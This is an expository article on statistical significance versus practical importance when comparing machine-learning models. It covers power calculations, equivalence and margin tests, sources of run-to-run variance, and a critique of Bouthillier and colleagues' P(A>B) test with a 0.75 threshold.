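# Statistical significance and practical importance in comparisons of machine-learning models

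## What a significance test says about two models, and what it leaves out

Researchers usually compare two machine-learning models by giving both the same test and subtracting one score from the other. The difference is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one as large. It is practically important if somebody would act on it, say by paying more for the better model or by adopting the method used to train it. A difference can have either property without the other, because significance depends on the amount of test data as well as on the size of the difference. With a very large test, a researcher can show almost beyond doubt that one model is better by an amount too small to matter in practice, while an important difference may not be statistically significant if the test is small.

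Ronald Fisher promoted the test of significance from 1925, and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, trying to improve on it, developed a rival theory between 1928 and 1933. Researchers who evaluate language models use these tests inconsistently. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, Miller (2024) described an industry habit of printing the highest score in bold without necessarily checking whether its lead is significant.

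### A gap that stays the same while its significance changes

Suppose A and B are two fixed, trained models, and A's accuracy is 0.3 percentage points higher than B's over all the questions the test might have contained. Exactly one of the models is right on 10% of those questions, a share called the discordance rate. A alone is therefore right on 5.15% of questions and B alone on 4.85%. The models are both right or both wrong on the other 90%, so those questions don't help show which model is better.

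To estimate how precisely a test of n questions measures the gap, we can score each question +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average score is the observed gap. The squared scores average 0.10, the discordance rate, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance of a single score is therefore 0.10 − 0.003², or about 0.10. If the questions are independent draws, the standard error of the average (the typical distance between the observed gap and the true one) is about √(0.10/n). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, uses the same approximation. Dividing the observed gap by its standard error gives the z-score, the number of standard errors between the gap and zero.

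| Questions (n) | Only A right | Only B right | Standard error | Expected z | p-value at that z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.5 | 48.5 | 1.00 point | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 515 | 485 | 0.32 points | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 100,000 | 5,150 | 4,850 | 0.10 points | 3.00 | 0.003 |

A leads by 0.3 points in every row. The null hypothesis, H0, is the claim that a test tries to reject, in this case that A and B have equal accuracy. The p-value is the probability, if H0 is true, of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction. It is not the probability that H0 is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z beyond 1.96. The lead is therefore far from significant on the smallest test set and well past the threshold on the largest.

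The effect size does not depend on the number of questions. Here it is 0.3 percentage points, or 0.003. Dividing by the standard deviation of the per-question differences, √0.10, gives a standardized effect size of about 0.0095, which is very small. The z-score is the standardized effect size multiplied by √n, so for any two models, using 100 times as many questions makes z ten times as large.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is here the models' accuracy. When the gap between two models is small, this variance is almost equal to their discordance rate, so a rate of 10% is realistic for models that are right about 89% of the time. For models near 50%, the variance is 0.25, and the same 0.3-point gap on 100,000 questions would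 have an expected z of only 1.9, just short of significance.

The arithmetic also assumes that the questions are independent, and often they are not. DROP, for example, is a reading test with several questions on each passage, and when Miller recomputed its standard errors to account for this grouping, they were about three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that held for A and B, the z of 3.0 would shrink to between 1.2 and 1.8. If the standard error is wrong, the reported p-value is wrong too, which is a separate problem from whether the gap matters.

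### Fisher's evidence and Neyman and Pearson's decisions

Fisher's test has one hypothesis, H0. Perezgonzalez (2015), in *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?*, describes five steps: the researcher picks a suitable test, states H0, computes p, judges whether p is small enough to be noteworthy, and interprets the result. A smaller p is stronger evidence against H0, but there is no sharp cutoff, so 0.049 and 0.051 mean about the same. Given the scores of A and B on 100,000 questions, a follower of Fisher would conclude that either something rare has happened or equal accuracy does not explain the scores well. Fisher wanted researchers to weigh such a result alongside other evidence and to repeat the experiment. However, none of the five steps requires the researcher to state how large a gap would be worth finding.

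In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson doubted that a test based on probability could, by itself, give valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis is true. They thought it could instead supply "rules to govern our behaviour", which would keep those who followed them from being wrong too often in the long run.

A rule of this kind needs a second hypothesis, the alternative H1, which the researcher accepts on rejecting H0. The researcher can make two errors: rejecting H0 when it is true, which happens at the false-positive rate, alpha, and accepting H0 when H1 is true, which happens at the false-negative rate, beta. Power, which is one minus beta, is how often the test rejects H0 when the effect named in H1 is real. Neyman and Pearson compared the trade-off to a court's choice between convicting the innocent and acquitting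 the guilty, which depends among other things on whether the penalty is death or a fine. They wrote that mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but that the balance between them "must be left to the investigator". For a company choosing between A and B, that balance depends on the cost of a pointless switch and the cost of a missed improvement, which the test scores don't measure.

In 1928 Neyman and Pearson proposed, on intuitive grounds, building tests by comparing likelihoods. In 1933 they proved that this is the best method in the simplest case, where H0 and H1 each fix the probability of every possible outcome. The result is now known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The test ranks outcomes by their probability under H1 divided by their probability under H0. It rejects H0 for the outcomes with the highest ratios, going down the list until their total probability under H0 reaches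 alpha. This order gives the rejected outcomes the highest total probability under H1 for that alpha, so no other test with the same alpha has more power.

The best test can be only modestly better than a plausible alternative. In one of their examples, the null hypothesis specifies the standard deviation of a population whose mean is known, and the researcher tests it at the 1% level with five observations. If the true standard deviation is twice the hypothesised one, the best test misses the difference 42% of the time. A test based on the ordinary sample variance, which ignores the known mean, misses it 49% of the time.

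The likelihood ratio for A and B depends heavily on the gap specified in H1. Under H0, A has an even chance of being right on a discordant question. If H1 is a gap of 0.3 points, that chance is 51.5%, so each discordant question A gets right multiplies the ratio by 1.03 and each one B gets right multiplies it by 0.97. With the counts in the bottom row of the table, 5,150 against 4,850, the ratio is about 90 to 1 in favour of H1. If H1 is instead a gap of one full point, A's chance is 55%, and the same counts favour H0 by more than 500 million to one. Yet p is 0.003 in both cases, so a researcher who sets alpha at 5% rejects H0 in both. "Significant" here means only that a gap of zero fits the data badly, even though a gap of one point fits them far worse.

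### Why power needs a number

A researcher can calculate alpha from H0 alone, because equal accuracy determines how z is distributed around zero. Beta also depends on the size of the true gap. "A and B differ" covers both a lead of 0.01 points and a lead of 10 points, and a test of ordinary length will nearly always miss the first but rarely the second. Power is therefore a curve, with a value for each possible true gap, and it becomes a single figure only once H1 specifies an effect size. For a true gap of 0.3 points, at an alpha of 5%, power is about 6% with 1,000 questions, 16% with 10,000 and 85% with 100,000.

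Shim (2025), in *Sequential Test for Practical Significance*, recounts the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 proposal to set H1 at the smallest effect that would matter in practice. If the true effect lies between zero and that value, a wrong decision does little harm. If the true effect is larger, the test has more power than the researcher planned for, so the beta computed at that value is a worst case. Someone therefore has to choose this value, which is called the minimum meaningful difference.

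It is easy to confuse with the minimum detectable effect, which is a matter of calculation: the true gap that a given test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. For two models on the same questions, with alpha at 5%,

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(discordance rate / n).

At a discordance rate of 10%, the formula gives a detectable gap of 2.8 points with 1,000 questions, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.28 with 100,000. Conversely, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 870 questions, a one-point gap 7,850 and a 0.3-point gap 87,000. Miller works through a similar case with a variance of 1/9 and finds that a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. On the same assumptions, a 0.3-point gap would take a hundred times as many. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

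To plan a test in this way, a researcher must guess the discordance rate before running it. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) does this for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks with a public leaderboard, using a regression that predicts how often two models will agree from the weaker model's accuracy and the accuracy gap between the two. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.97. The guess has a large effect on the minimum detectable effect. On 200 questions, the formula gives 3.1 points if the discordance rate is 2.5% and 5.4 points if it is 7.5%.

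*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* points out that the minimum detectable effect differs from the threshold for significance. With 1,000 questions, an observed gap of 1.96 points is significant, although the minimum detectable effect is 2.8. The paper adds that effects below the minimum are "more often missed than found". That is a little too strong, since a true gap of 1.96 points would be significant about half the time, and only smaller gaps would be missed more often than that. But its warning about small tests is sound. If a test with 200 questions finds "no significant difference" between two ways of selecting video frames, the result establishes very little.

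In most published tests, researchers follow neither Fisher nor Neyman and Pearson consistently. Perezgonzalez calls the usual practice, null hypothesis significance testing, an incompatible blend of the two, with its procedure taken mostly from Neyman and Pearson and its philosophy mostly from Fisher. Researchers adopt a 5% alpha, which the psychologist Lakens describes as a convention without strong justification. They then read p both as the strength of the evidence and as the error rate of the single study. They write H1 as the bare denial of H0, with no effect size, and may never mention beta, though Perezgonzalez notes that Neyman and Pearson often left H1 vague too. When p exceeds alpha, they may ignore the result, accept H0 or conclude nothing. Under the Neyman-Pearson rules, a researcher may then accept H0 only if power is good, conventionally 80% or more, and should otherwise conclude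 nothing.

Both mistakes are easy to make with A and B. If a team tests the models on 1,000 questions, gets a p-value of 0.76 and reports that they perform equally, it has accepted H0 from a test with 6% power to detect the true gap. Another team might use 100,000 questions, get a p-value of 0.003 and announce an improvement without having stated how large an improvement would be worth reporting.

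### Three ways to write the hypotheses

Naming a minimum meaningful difference for the power calculation does not make the test check whether the true gap is that large. Suppose a team decides that one point is the smallest gap it cares about, and runs the 7,850 questions that give 80% power to detect it. The standard error is then 0.36 points, so the team rejects H0 for any observed lead above 0.70 points, even one smaller than the one-point minimum. Rejecting H0 shows only that the true gap is not zero. Shim similarly objects that Wald's device controls the risk of confusing zero with the named value but not the risk of declaring a trivial effect important.

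The remedy is to include the difference in the hypotheses as a margin, m. The gain is A's accuracy minus B's. A researcher then has three main options.

- H0: the gain is zero. H1: the gain is not zero. This is the ordinary test, and it answers the question whether there is any difference at all. No margin appears in it. If two distinct models are never exactly equal, as some statisticians argue, a large enough test will always reject H0.
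- H0: the gain is at most m. H1: the gain is more than m. Here the question is whether A is better by enough to matter. Shim's example is an advertising campaign, where a rise of 0.1% in the click-through rate may be real without covering the campaign's cost, while a rise of 5% would justify it.
- H0: the gap, in either direction, is at least m. H1: the gap is smaller than m. This is an equivalence test, and the question is whether the two models are close enough to count as tied. The differences between −m and m form the region of practical equivalence. The burden of proof is reversed, since closeness is now the claim that needs evidence. As Lakens puts it, such tests let a researcher reject the presence of any effect that he or she cares about.

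The non-inferiority test is a one-sided version of the equivalence test. Its H0 is that A is worse than B by m or more. It suits a researcher who would accept a cheaper or faster system as long as it performs only slightly worse.

The results below for the three null hypotheses use an alpha of 5%, a margin of one point, and an observed gap of 0.3 points at each test-set size.

| Questions (n) | H0: gain is zero | H0: gain is at most 1 point | H0: gap is at least 1 point |
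|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | not rejected | not rejected | not rejected |
| 10,000 | not rejected | not rejected | rejected |
| 100,000 | rejected | not rejected | rejected |

On 1,000 questions the researcher learns almost nothing. On 10,000 the models might or might not be equal, but the observed gap is 2.2 standard errors below one point, so the researcher can rule out a difference that matters. On 100,000 the data show both that the models differ and that the difference is too small to matter. These findings are compatible because the first rules out a gap of zero and the second rules out a gap of one point. But a researcher who reported only the ordinary test would announce an improvement on 100,000 questions, where the evidence against an improvement worth having is strongest.

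The conclusion depends on the margin m. If the team had set m at 0.1 points, the same 100,000 questions would have given a z of 2.0, above the 1.64 that a one-sided test requires, and the team would have rejected the hypothesis that the gain is at most m. A team that was free to choose m after seeing the scores could reach either conclusion.

### Trained models and learning algorithms

So far A and B have been two fixed models. Researchers who propose a new training method usually want to make a broader claim, that their learning algorithm is better than another. A learning algorithm is the whole procedure that produces a model from data. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the distinction with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells needs the best trained model,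 because it will build that model into the instrument. A company that sells an email program that learns to filter each user's junk mail needs the best learning algorithm, because the program will keep training on messages the company has never seen.

The measured gap between two trained models varies for two main reasons. Another equally good set of questions would have given a different gap, which Wang calls data noise. A language model may also answer the same question differently on a second attempt, which Wang calls prediction noise. The wording of the prompt and the way the evaluator extracts the answer add to it. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only prediction noise, but the reduction can be large. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang followed two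 training runs that began from the same checkpoint and tested them on 500 software-repair tasks. A paired comparison gave a z of 1.7, and averaging each task's results over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Better measurement, like adding questions, can therefore make a difference significant without showing whether it matters in practice.

A comparison of learning algorithms has further sources of variation, because every run produces a different model. Dietterich's null hypothesis is therefore that the two algorithms have the same error rate on average over randomly drawn training sets of a given size as well as over test examples. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) list what can change between runs: the sample of training data, the initial weights, the order of the examples, the random alterations that augment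 the data, the random switching-off of units (dropout), and the outcome of tuning the hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn. On five tasks in vision, language and biology, they varied each of the training-time sources 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data changed the scores most. The initial weights generally accounted for less than half as much variance, and tuning accounted for about as much as the initial weights. The combined variation was of the same order as the improvements reported in successive papers.

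The z-scores calculated above for A and B include none of this. They essentially come from McNemar's test, which compares the two counts of discordant questions. Dietterich warned that this test uses a single training set and does not measure the variation due to training. Suppose that each algorithm's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points from run to run. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, more than twice the 0.3-point gap, and adding test questions will not reduce it. Even two runs of the same algorithm may differ significantly. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in the random seed used in training, and found significant differences more often than chance predicts on one question-answering benchmark and less often on another, HellaSwag.

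To draw conclusions about the algorithms, then, a researcher has to train each one several times and choose a measure to compare across the runs. One option is the average score, but Bouthillier and colleagues prefer P(A>B), the probability that a single run of algorithm A scores higher than a single run of algorithm B.

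## Testing how often one algorithm beats another

Bouthillier and colleagues applied the Neyman-Pearson framework to deep-learning benchmarks, where a fair comparison takes many training runs and most researchers can run only a few. They measured where the variation between runs comes from, looked for a way to average over it with little computation, and proposed a test with two thresholds. To pass, algorithm A must beat algorithm B more often than chance would explain, and the data must also be consistent with A winning more than 75% of the time.

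### The variance study and later measurements

The group used five tasks and models that are small by current standards. They trained VGG11, an image network, to classify small photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset, and a second image network to outline objects in PascalVOC pictures. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and to decide whether one text implies another (RTE). For the fifth task, they trained a network with a single hidden layer to predict how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule.

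The researchers imitated a fresh sample of data by drawing training examples with replacement from the pooled dataset and testing the model on examples left over. They did 200 runs for each source of variation, plus 200 more with every seed fixed, to measure the numerical noise that remains.

Tuning takes too much compute to repeat 200 times, so researchers ran 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials for each of three methods (random search, Bayesian optimisation, and a grid search with slightly shifted grids). In most cases the spread in results between searches stabilised before the fiftieth trial, so longer searches would not have made the outcome more repeatable, at least in search spaces as simple as these.

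The order of the training examples mattered about as much as the initial weights, and both mattered less than resampling the data. Much of the effect of resampling comes from the limited size of the test set. If a model is right on 90% of all possible questions, its accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.9 points on a random sample of 250 questions and 0.3 points on a sample of 10,000. These figures come from the binomial formula, which matched the observed spread well on the three classification tasks. Since only this sampling noise shrinks with a larger test set, the ranking of these sources of variation should depend on the benchmark.

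Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with that, although none repeats the whole 2021 design. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) used only five to ten problems per domain. Two training runs with the same held-out problems differed by 1.5 points, while changing the held-out problems changed the score by 11.0 points. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), the standard deviation was 0.012 across data folds and 0.005 across batch orders. However, the figure for data folds comes from three folds, and it rose to 0.031 under another ordering scheme. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found the reverse for a fine-tuned language model, where variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote.

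The initial weights can also have a large effect. In *Uncertain but Useful* (2025), a small network for recognising handwritten digits usually scored about 99%, but fell to 94% with some initial weights. The paper compared this effect with those of other random seeds and small numerical perturbations, so it does not show that initialisation matters more than a new sample of data.

Bouthillier and colleagues also warned that the contributions of the separate sources of variation do not add up to the total. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, confirmed this for image generators scored by FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images. Retraining a generator moved its score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same one. The standard deviation between training runs was 77% of its full value when only the random noise in the training objective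 varied, 67% when only the initial weights varied, and 51% when only the data order varied. Squared and added together, these come to 129% of the full variance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) shows a similar overlap for a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of its loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. These estimates are rough because each condition had only five models.

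The 2021 study did not measure variation from pretraining, which now matters more. Every BERT run started from the same pretrained model, and only the weights of the final classifier were random. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports results for 98 models, made by combining each of seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in those results. A researcher who fine-tunes one downloaded model many times may therefore miss most of the variation that would appear if the pretraining were repeated too.

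### Why more randomness gives a steadier average

Suppose a researcher trains an algorithm k times and averages the scores. If V is the variance of a single run's score and ρ is the average correlation between runs, then

variance of the average = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV.

The first term shrinks as k grows. The second approaches ρV, and no number of further runs will remove it.

Runs are correlated when they share an arbitrary choice. If all 100 runs use a test set that happens to be easy, all 100 scores come out too high, and averaging them doesn't remove the error. Fixing the test set also makes the scores vary less, which can look like precision. Drawing a new split for every run makes the scores vary more, but their average is more accurate.

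For example, suppose a single run has a standard deviation of one point. The average of 100 uncorrelated runs then has a standard error of 0.10 points. If the correlation between runs is 0.1, the standard error rises to 0.33 points. If it is 0.5, the standard error is 0.71 points, about the same as for two uncorrelated runs.

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, use a formula of the same form for repeated random splits of a dataset. They point out that retraining on one fixed split averages out only the errors that change with the random seed, not those that every run makes on the same test examples, so repeating a deterministic algorithm on that split gains nothing. By contrast, using 20 different splits of real datasets reduced the evaluation noise as much as a test set up to about 11 times larger would have.

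The ideal procedure repeats every step for each run, including the tuning. With 200 trials per search, 100 runs would take about 20,000 trainings. Tuning once and reusing the settings takes about 300, but the results of all 100 runs then depend on the luck of a single search. Bouthillier and colleagues measured 1,070 hours for the ideal procedure and 21 hours for tuning once, a factor of 51.

How well the faster procedure works depends on what else varies between runs. When only the initial weights changed, which was then the predominant practice, 100 runs were equivalent to at most about two runs of the ideal procedure. Resampling the data raised this to between two and ten. Varying everything except the tuning raised it to between two and 100, depending on the task, and took no more computing time than varying the weights alone. The 100 came from the protein-binding task, where tuning added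 relatively little variation.

### The measure and its two hypotheses

Researchers often call A better if its average score exceeds B's by some threshold, which they may never state. Bouthillier and colleagues objected that such a threshold depends on the problem, since a point of accuracy may be a large gain on one benchmark and a trivial one on another. P(A>B) has the same scale on every task. It is 0.5 when neither algorithm wins more often and 1 when A always wins. In the earlier example, where the two algorithms' average scores were 0.3 points apart and each had a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, P(A>B) is about 0.66 if the scores are independent and normally distributed.

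The algorithm that wins more often can still have the lower average. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. With 3,000 training reviews, XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT in roughly 70 to 85% of single-split comparisons. But it occasionally failed to learn the task, and those failures lowered its average to slightly below BERT's.

The null hypothesis, H0, is P(A>B) = 0.5, and the alternative, H1, is P(A>B) = gamma. Gamma is a minimum meaningful difference, expressed as a win rate instead of a number of points. Bouthillier and colleagues' test requires a result to be both significant, meaning that noise does not explain it, and meaningful, meaning that it is large enough to satisfy H1.

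They wrote that "community standards" should determine gamma. They suggested 0.75, but did not say who would set the standard or how. The Neyman-Pearson procedure requires the researcher to choose gamma in advance. In Perezgonzalez's account, the researcher sets the effect size, alpha, beta and sample size before collecting data, and a researcher who planned for an alpha of 5% may not claim 1% after seeing a small p-value.

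### Running the test

After fixing gamma, the two error rates and the number of runs, the researcher gives each run its own set of random seeds. A and B both train with that set, so they receive the same split of the data and, where possible, the same data order and augmentation. This pairing cancels out random variation that the two algorithms share. Using the same seed for the initial weights is harmless but helps little if A and B have different architectures.

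Pairing also changes P(A>B). If the paired scores in the example above have a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 0.71 to 0.35 points, and the same 0.3-point gap gives a P(A>B) of 0.80 instead of 0.66. Anyone who reports P(A>B) should therefore also report how they paired the runs.

The estimate of P(A>B) is the share of pairs in which A scores higher. To find its uncertainty with the percentile bootstrap, the researcher randomly draws as many pairs as there were originally, with replacement, computes A's share of wins among them, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend this method when P(A>B) is below 0.95.

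- If the lower bound is 0.5 or less, the result is not significant. Noise alone could explain it, and the researcher should draw no conclusion.
- If the upper bound is gamma or less, the result is not meaningful. The lower bound may be above 0.5, but A wins too seldom for the difference to count.
- If the lower bound is above 0.5 and the upper bound is above gamma, the result is both significant and meaningful. The researcher concludes that A is better under the conditions of the experiment.

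With 29 pairs and a gamma of 0.75, A needs 20 wins. That is a share of 0.69, with an interval from about 0.52 to 0.86, so both conditions hold. A passes even though its observed share is below gamma, because only the interval's upper bound has to exceed gamma. With 19 wins, the lower bound drops to 0.48 and the result is not significant. If A won 120 of 200 pairs, the interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.67, and the result would be significant but not meaningful, because the upper bound would be below gamma.

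Bouthillier and colleagues also advise authors to highlight every algorithm within the significance bounds in a table of results, not only the one with the highest score. The test requires control over training, so it does not apply to a model that a researcher can only buy access to, because the choice of test data is the only remaining source of variation.

### Where 0.75 comes from

To relate their thresholds to actual progress, the group compared published improvements from Papers with Code, a website that listed benchmark results, with the standard deviation σ they had measured on their own tasks. Using linear regression, they estimated the average improvement at 1.9952σ, and they used this as the threshold for comparing averages. To choose gamma, they ran simulations that varied both gamma and the number of runs, and they chose 0.75 because it was "robust across all case studies". In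 their recommendations, they add that 0.75 separates benchmark noise well from published improvements.

The two thresholds are far apart. The paper converts between them with the formula gap = Φ⁻¹(gamma) × σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, a gamma of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.67σ, and the average published improvement corresponds to a P(A>B) of about 0.98. If σ is the standard deviation of one run's score and the runs are independent, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2σ, and the two figures become 0.95σ and 0.92. Either way, an algorithm can reach 0.75 with half the average published improvement or less. So 0.75 is a fairly lenient standard compared with the improvements the field has published, and its derivation does not depend on what an improvement is worth to the model's users.

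### How many runs it takes

To calculate the number of runs, Bouthillier and colleagues used a formula that the statistician Gottfried Noether published in 1987. For alpha and beta both at 5%, the number of runs of each algorithm is

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² / (6 × (gamma − 0.5)²).

At a gamma of 0.75, this gives a sample size of 29. The sample size grows with the inverse square of gamma's distance from 0.5, so it passes 700 at a gamma of 0.55, and Bouthillier and colleagues considered values below 0.6 impractical to detect. They set beta equal to alpha, which is the strictest choice in the range that Neyman and Pearson proposed, from alpha up to 20%, according to Perezgonzalez. A worked example in *FAQ/pownp*, a Cambridge help page on the CBU statistics Wiki, uses the more common 80% power and a two-sided alpha of 5%, and gets 21 observations per group for an effect of the same size.

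The formula above is for the Mann-Whitney test on two independent samples, so it does not quite fit the procedure. That test compares every run of A with every run of B, which makes 841 comparisons when each has 29 runs. Counting wins among 29 pairs uses only 29 of those comparisons and gives less information. *Sample Size Determination for Some Common Nonparametric Tests* (Noether, 1987) treats counting wins separately, as the sign test, and the formula for that test has a 4 where the one above has a 6.

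| Gamma | Runs of each algorithm, Mann-Whitney formula | Pairs of runs, sign-test formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 722 | 1,083 |
| 0.60 | 181 | 271 |
| 0.75 | 29 | 44 |

If P(A>B) is 0.75 and the 29 pairs are independent, an exact calculation shows that A reaches the required 20 wins 83% of the time. The false-negative rate is therefore 17%, which is above the planned 5% but below Neyman and Pearson's ceiling. If the algorithms are equal, A reaches 20 wins 3% of the time. Pairing may recover some of the lost power by raising P(A>B).

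Happ, Bathke and Brunner (2018), in *Optimal sample size planning for the Wilcoxon‐Mann‐Whitney test*, describe another approximation in Noether's formula, which matters even for independent samples. The formula assumes that the test statistic has the same variance whether or not the two groups differ. They warn that the two variances can be very different, so a study planned with the formula may be too small or too large.

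### Simulated error rates

Bouthillier and colleagues used simulations to compare their test with the usual criteria. They drew scores from normal distributions with the variances they had measured on the five tasks, and shifted A's mean so that P(A>B) ranged from 0.4 to 1. To imitate the procedure that tunes each algorithm only once, they first drew an error shared by all of an algorithm's runs, representing the luck of that single search, and then drew 50 scores around it. In the table, a false positive means concluding that A is better when P(A>B) is 0.5 or less, and a miss means failing to conclude that A is better when P(A>B) is at least 0.75.

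| Criterion | Threshold | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of each algorithm | gap of 1.9952σ | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs | gap of 1.9952σ | under 5% | about 90% |
| P(A>B) from 50 pairs | gamma of 0.75 | about 5% | about 30% |

When two algorithms are compared on single runs, noise can make one look better than an equally good one, and it often hides a real improvement. The difference between two runs of equally good algorithms has a standard deviation of 1.4σ, so it exceeds 2σ in A's favour about 8% of the time by chance, close to the simulated rate.

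Averaging 50 runs increases the misses because it measures the gap precisely, with a standard error of about 0.2σ under the ideal procedure, and the criterion then rejects nearly every improvement smaller than 2σ. By the paper's conversion, that includes almost every improvement with a P(A>B) between 0.75 and 0.98. The proposed test therefore does better in the table largely because its threshold is lower. Bouthillier and colleagues say that the threshold is the main problem with comparing averages, and that a t-test avoids it by adjusting the threshold to the variance and the number of runs. The simulation is good evidence against a fixed threshold of 2σ, but weaker evidence that counting wins is better than a well-designed test on averages.

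The 30% miss rate is for the procedure that tunes only once. When tuning was repeated for each run, the test came close to an ideal judge that knows the true variances. This is consistent with a binomial calculation. With 50 independent pairs, A needs at least 33 wins, and it gets them about 94% of the time when P(A>B) is 0.75. Most of the misses therefore seem to come from tuning only once, because all the runs share the luck of that one tuning. More runs with the same settings would not remove this effect.

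The simulated rates also depend on scores being normally distributed. Scores on the group's own tasks were close to normal, except on SST-2, where the small test set limited the number of possible scores. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, checked the assumption more widely. They examined 122 combinations of model and task, with 100 seeds for each, and 71 failed a test of normality. Since a test with 100 scores can detect trivial departures, they also measured the size of the departures. They found 39 substantial ones, 37 in models that forecast time series and two in image classifiers. The forecasting models also produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as the image classifiers. Counting wins requires no particular distribution, so the test remains usable for forecasting models, but the error rates in the table and the conversion between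 gamma and σ may not hold for them.

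## What the test of outperforming does and does not establish

Bouthillier and colleagues call a result both significant and meaningful when algorithm A passes the test. "Significant" is well supported, since with the recommended 29 pairs of runs, an algorithm no better than its rival passes only about 3% of the time. "Meaningful" is harder to defend, because A can pass with an observed win rate below gamma.

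The calculations below are not from the 2021 paper unless the text says so. They assume that the pairs are independent and have no ties, and that there are enough bootstrap resamples for the binomial distribution to give the interval. Those involving average scores or gaps also assume that scores are normally distributed.

### Win rates between 0.5 and 0.75

Under the null hypothesis, P(A>B) is exactly 0.5, and under the alternative it is exactly gamma. Both hypotheses are false if the true value lies in between, such as 0.65 when gamma is 0.75. In their simulations, Bouthillier and colleagues treated these intermediate values as a third region. They counted false positives only at 0.5 or below and false negatives only at gamma or above, so neither error rate covers that region.

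The test's behavior depends on the number of runs. To pass, A must win at least 20 pairs when there are 29, and at least 138 when there are 200.

| True P(A>B) | 29 pairs: A passes | 200 pairs: A passes | 200 pairs: significant, not meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.60 | 21% | 1% | 78% |
| 0.65 | 41% | 13% | 86% |
| 0.70 | 64% | 65% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 83% | 98% | 2% |

With 29 pairs, an algorithm A that beats B 65% of the time has a 41% chance of passing. The label "meaningful" is then wrong by the test's own definition, because 65% is below the threshold gamma, which is 75%. With 200 pairs, A usually gets the middle verdict, "significant, not meaningful", which requires the whole interval to lie between 0.5 and gamma. To reach that verdict, the researcher must reject both the claim that A is no better than B and the claim that A wins at least 75% of the time. A pass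 requires rejecting only the first. The test therefore requires stronger evidence to call an improvement unimportant than to call it important.

A researcher can defend the test with Wald's argument that a wrong decision does little harm when P(A>B) lies between the two hypotheses, so the error rates there need no control. The hypotheses can also be easily repaired by restating them as "0.5 or less" and "gamma or more". Because A's chance of passing rises with P(A>B), the error rates under these hypotheses are highest at 0.5 and at gamma. This defence is good for someone who has to pick A or B and would lose little either way if P(A>B) were 0.65, but poor for someone who publishes "meaningful" as a finding, since readers will take it as a claim about the size of the effect.

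*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) estimates the probability that one algorithm will beat another on a new dataset. It recommends calling the first algorithm better if the mean estimate is at least 0.70 and calling the two equivalent if it is below 0.55, so an estimate of 0.62 supports neither claim. The 0.70 threshold applies to the mean estimate, whereas Bouthillier and colleagues compare their threshold, gamma, with the upper end of an interval.

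### What the upper bound can show

The interval for 20 wins in 29 pairs, about 0.52 to 0.86, includes win rates high enough to be meaningful, but it also includes 0.55. The condition that the interval include a meaningful effect is easiest to meet in small experiments, because fewer runs give a wider interval.

At the recommended size it has no effect on a significant result. To overturn one, the whole interval has to fit between 0.5 and 0.75, so its half-width can be at most 0.125. By the normal approximation, the half-width for an observed win rate in the middle of that range is

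1.96 × √(0.625 × 0.375 / n),

which falls to 0.125 when n is 57.6. With fewer than about 58 pairs, then, every significant result is automatically "meaningful". Under the bootstrap, the first exception is 37 wins in 59 pairs, with an interval from 0.508 to 0.746.

The condition can still distinguish between results that are not significant. If A wins 16 or fewer of 29 pairs, the upper bound is below 0.75 and the researcher can rule out a win rate as high as gamma. If A wins 17, 18 or 19, both equality and a meaningful improvement remain possible. Bouthillier and colleagues advise drawing no conclusion whenever the lower bound is 0.5 or less, which would treat both cases the same.

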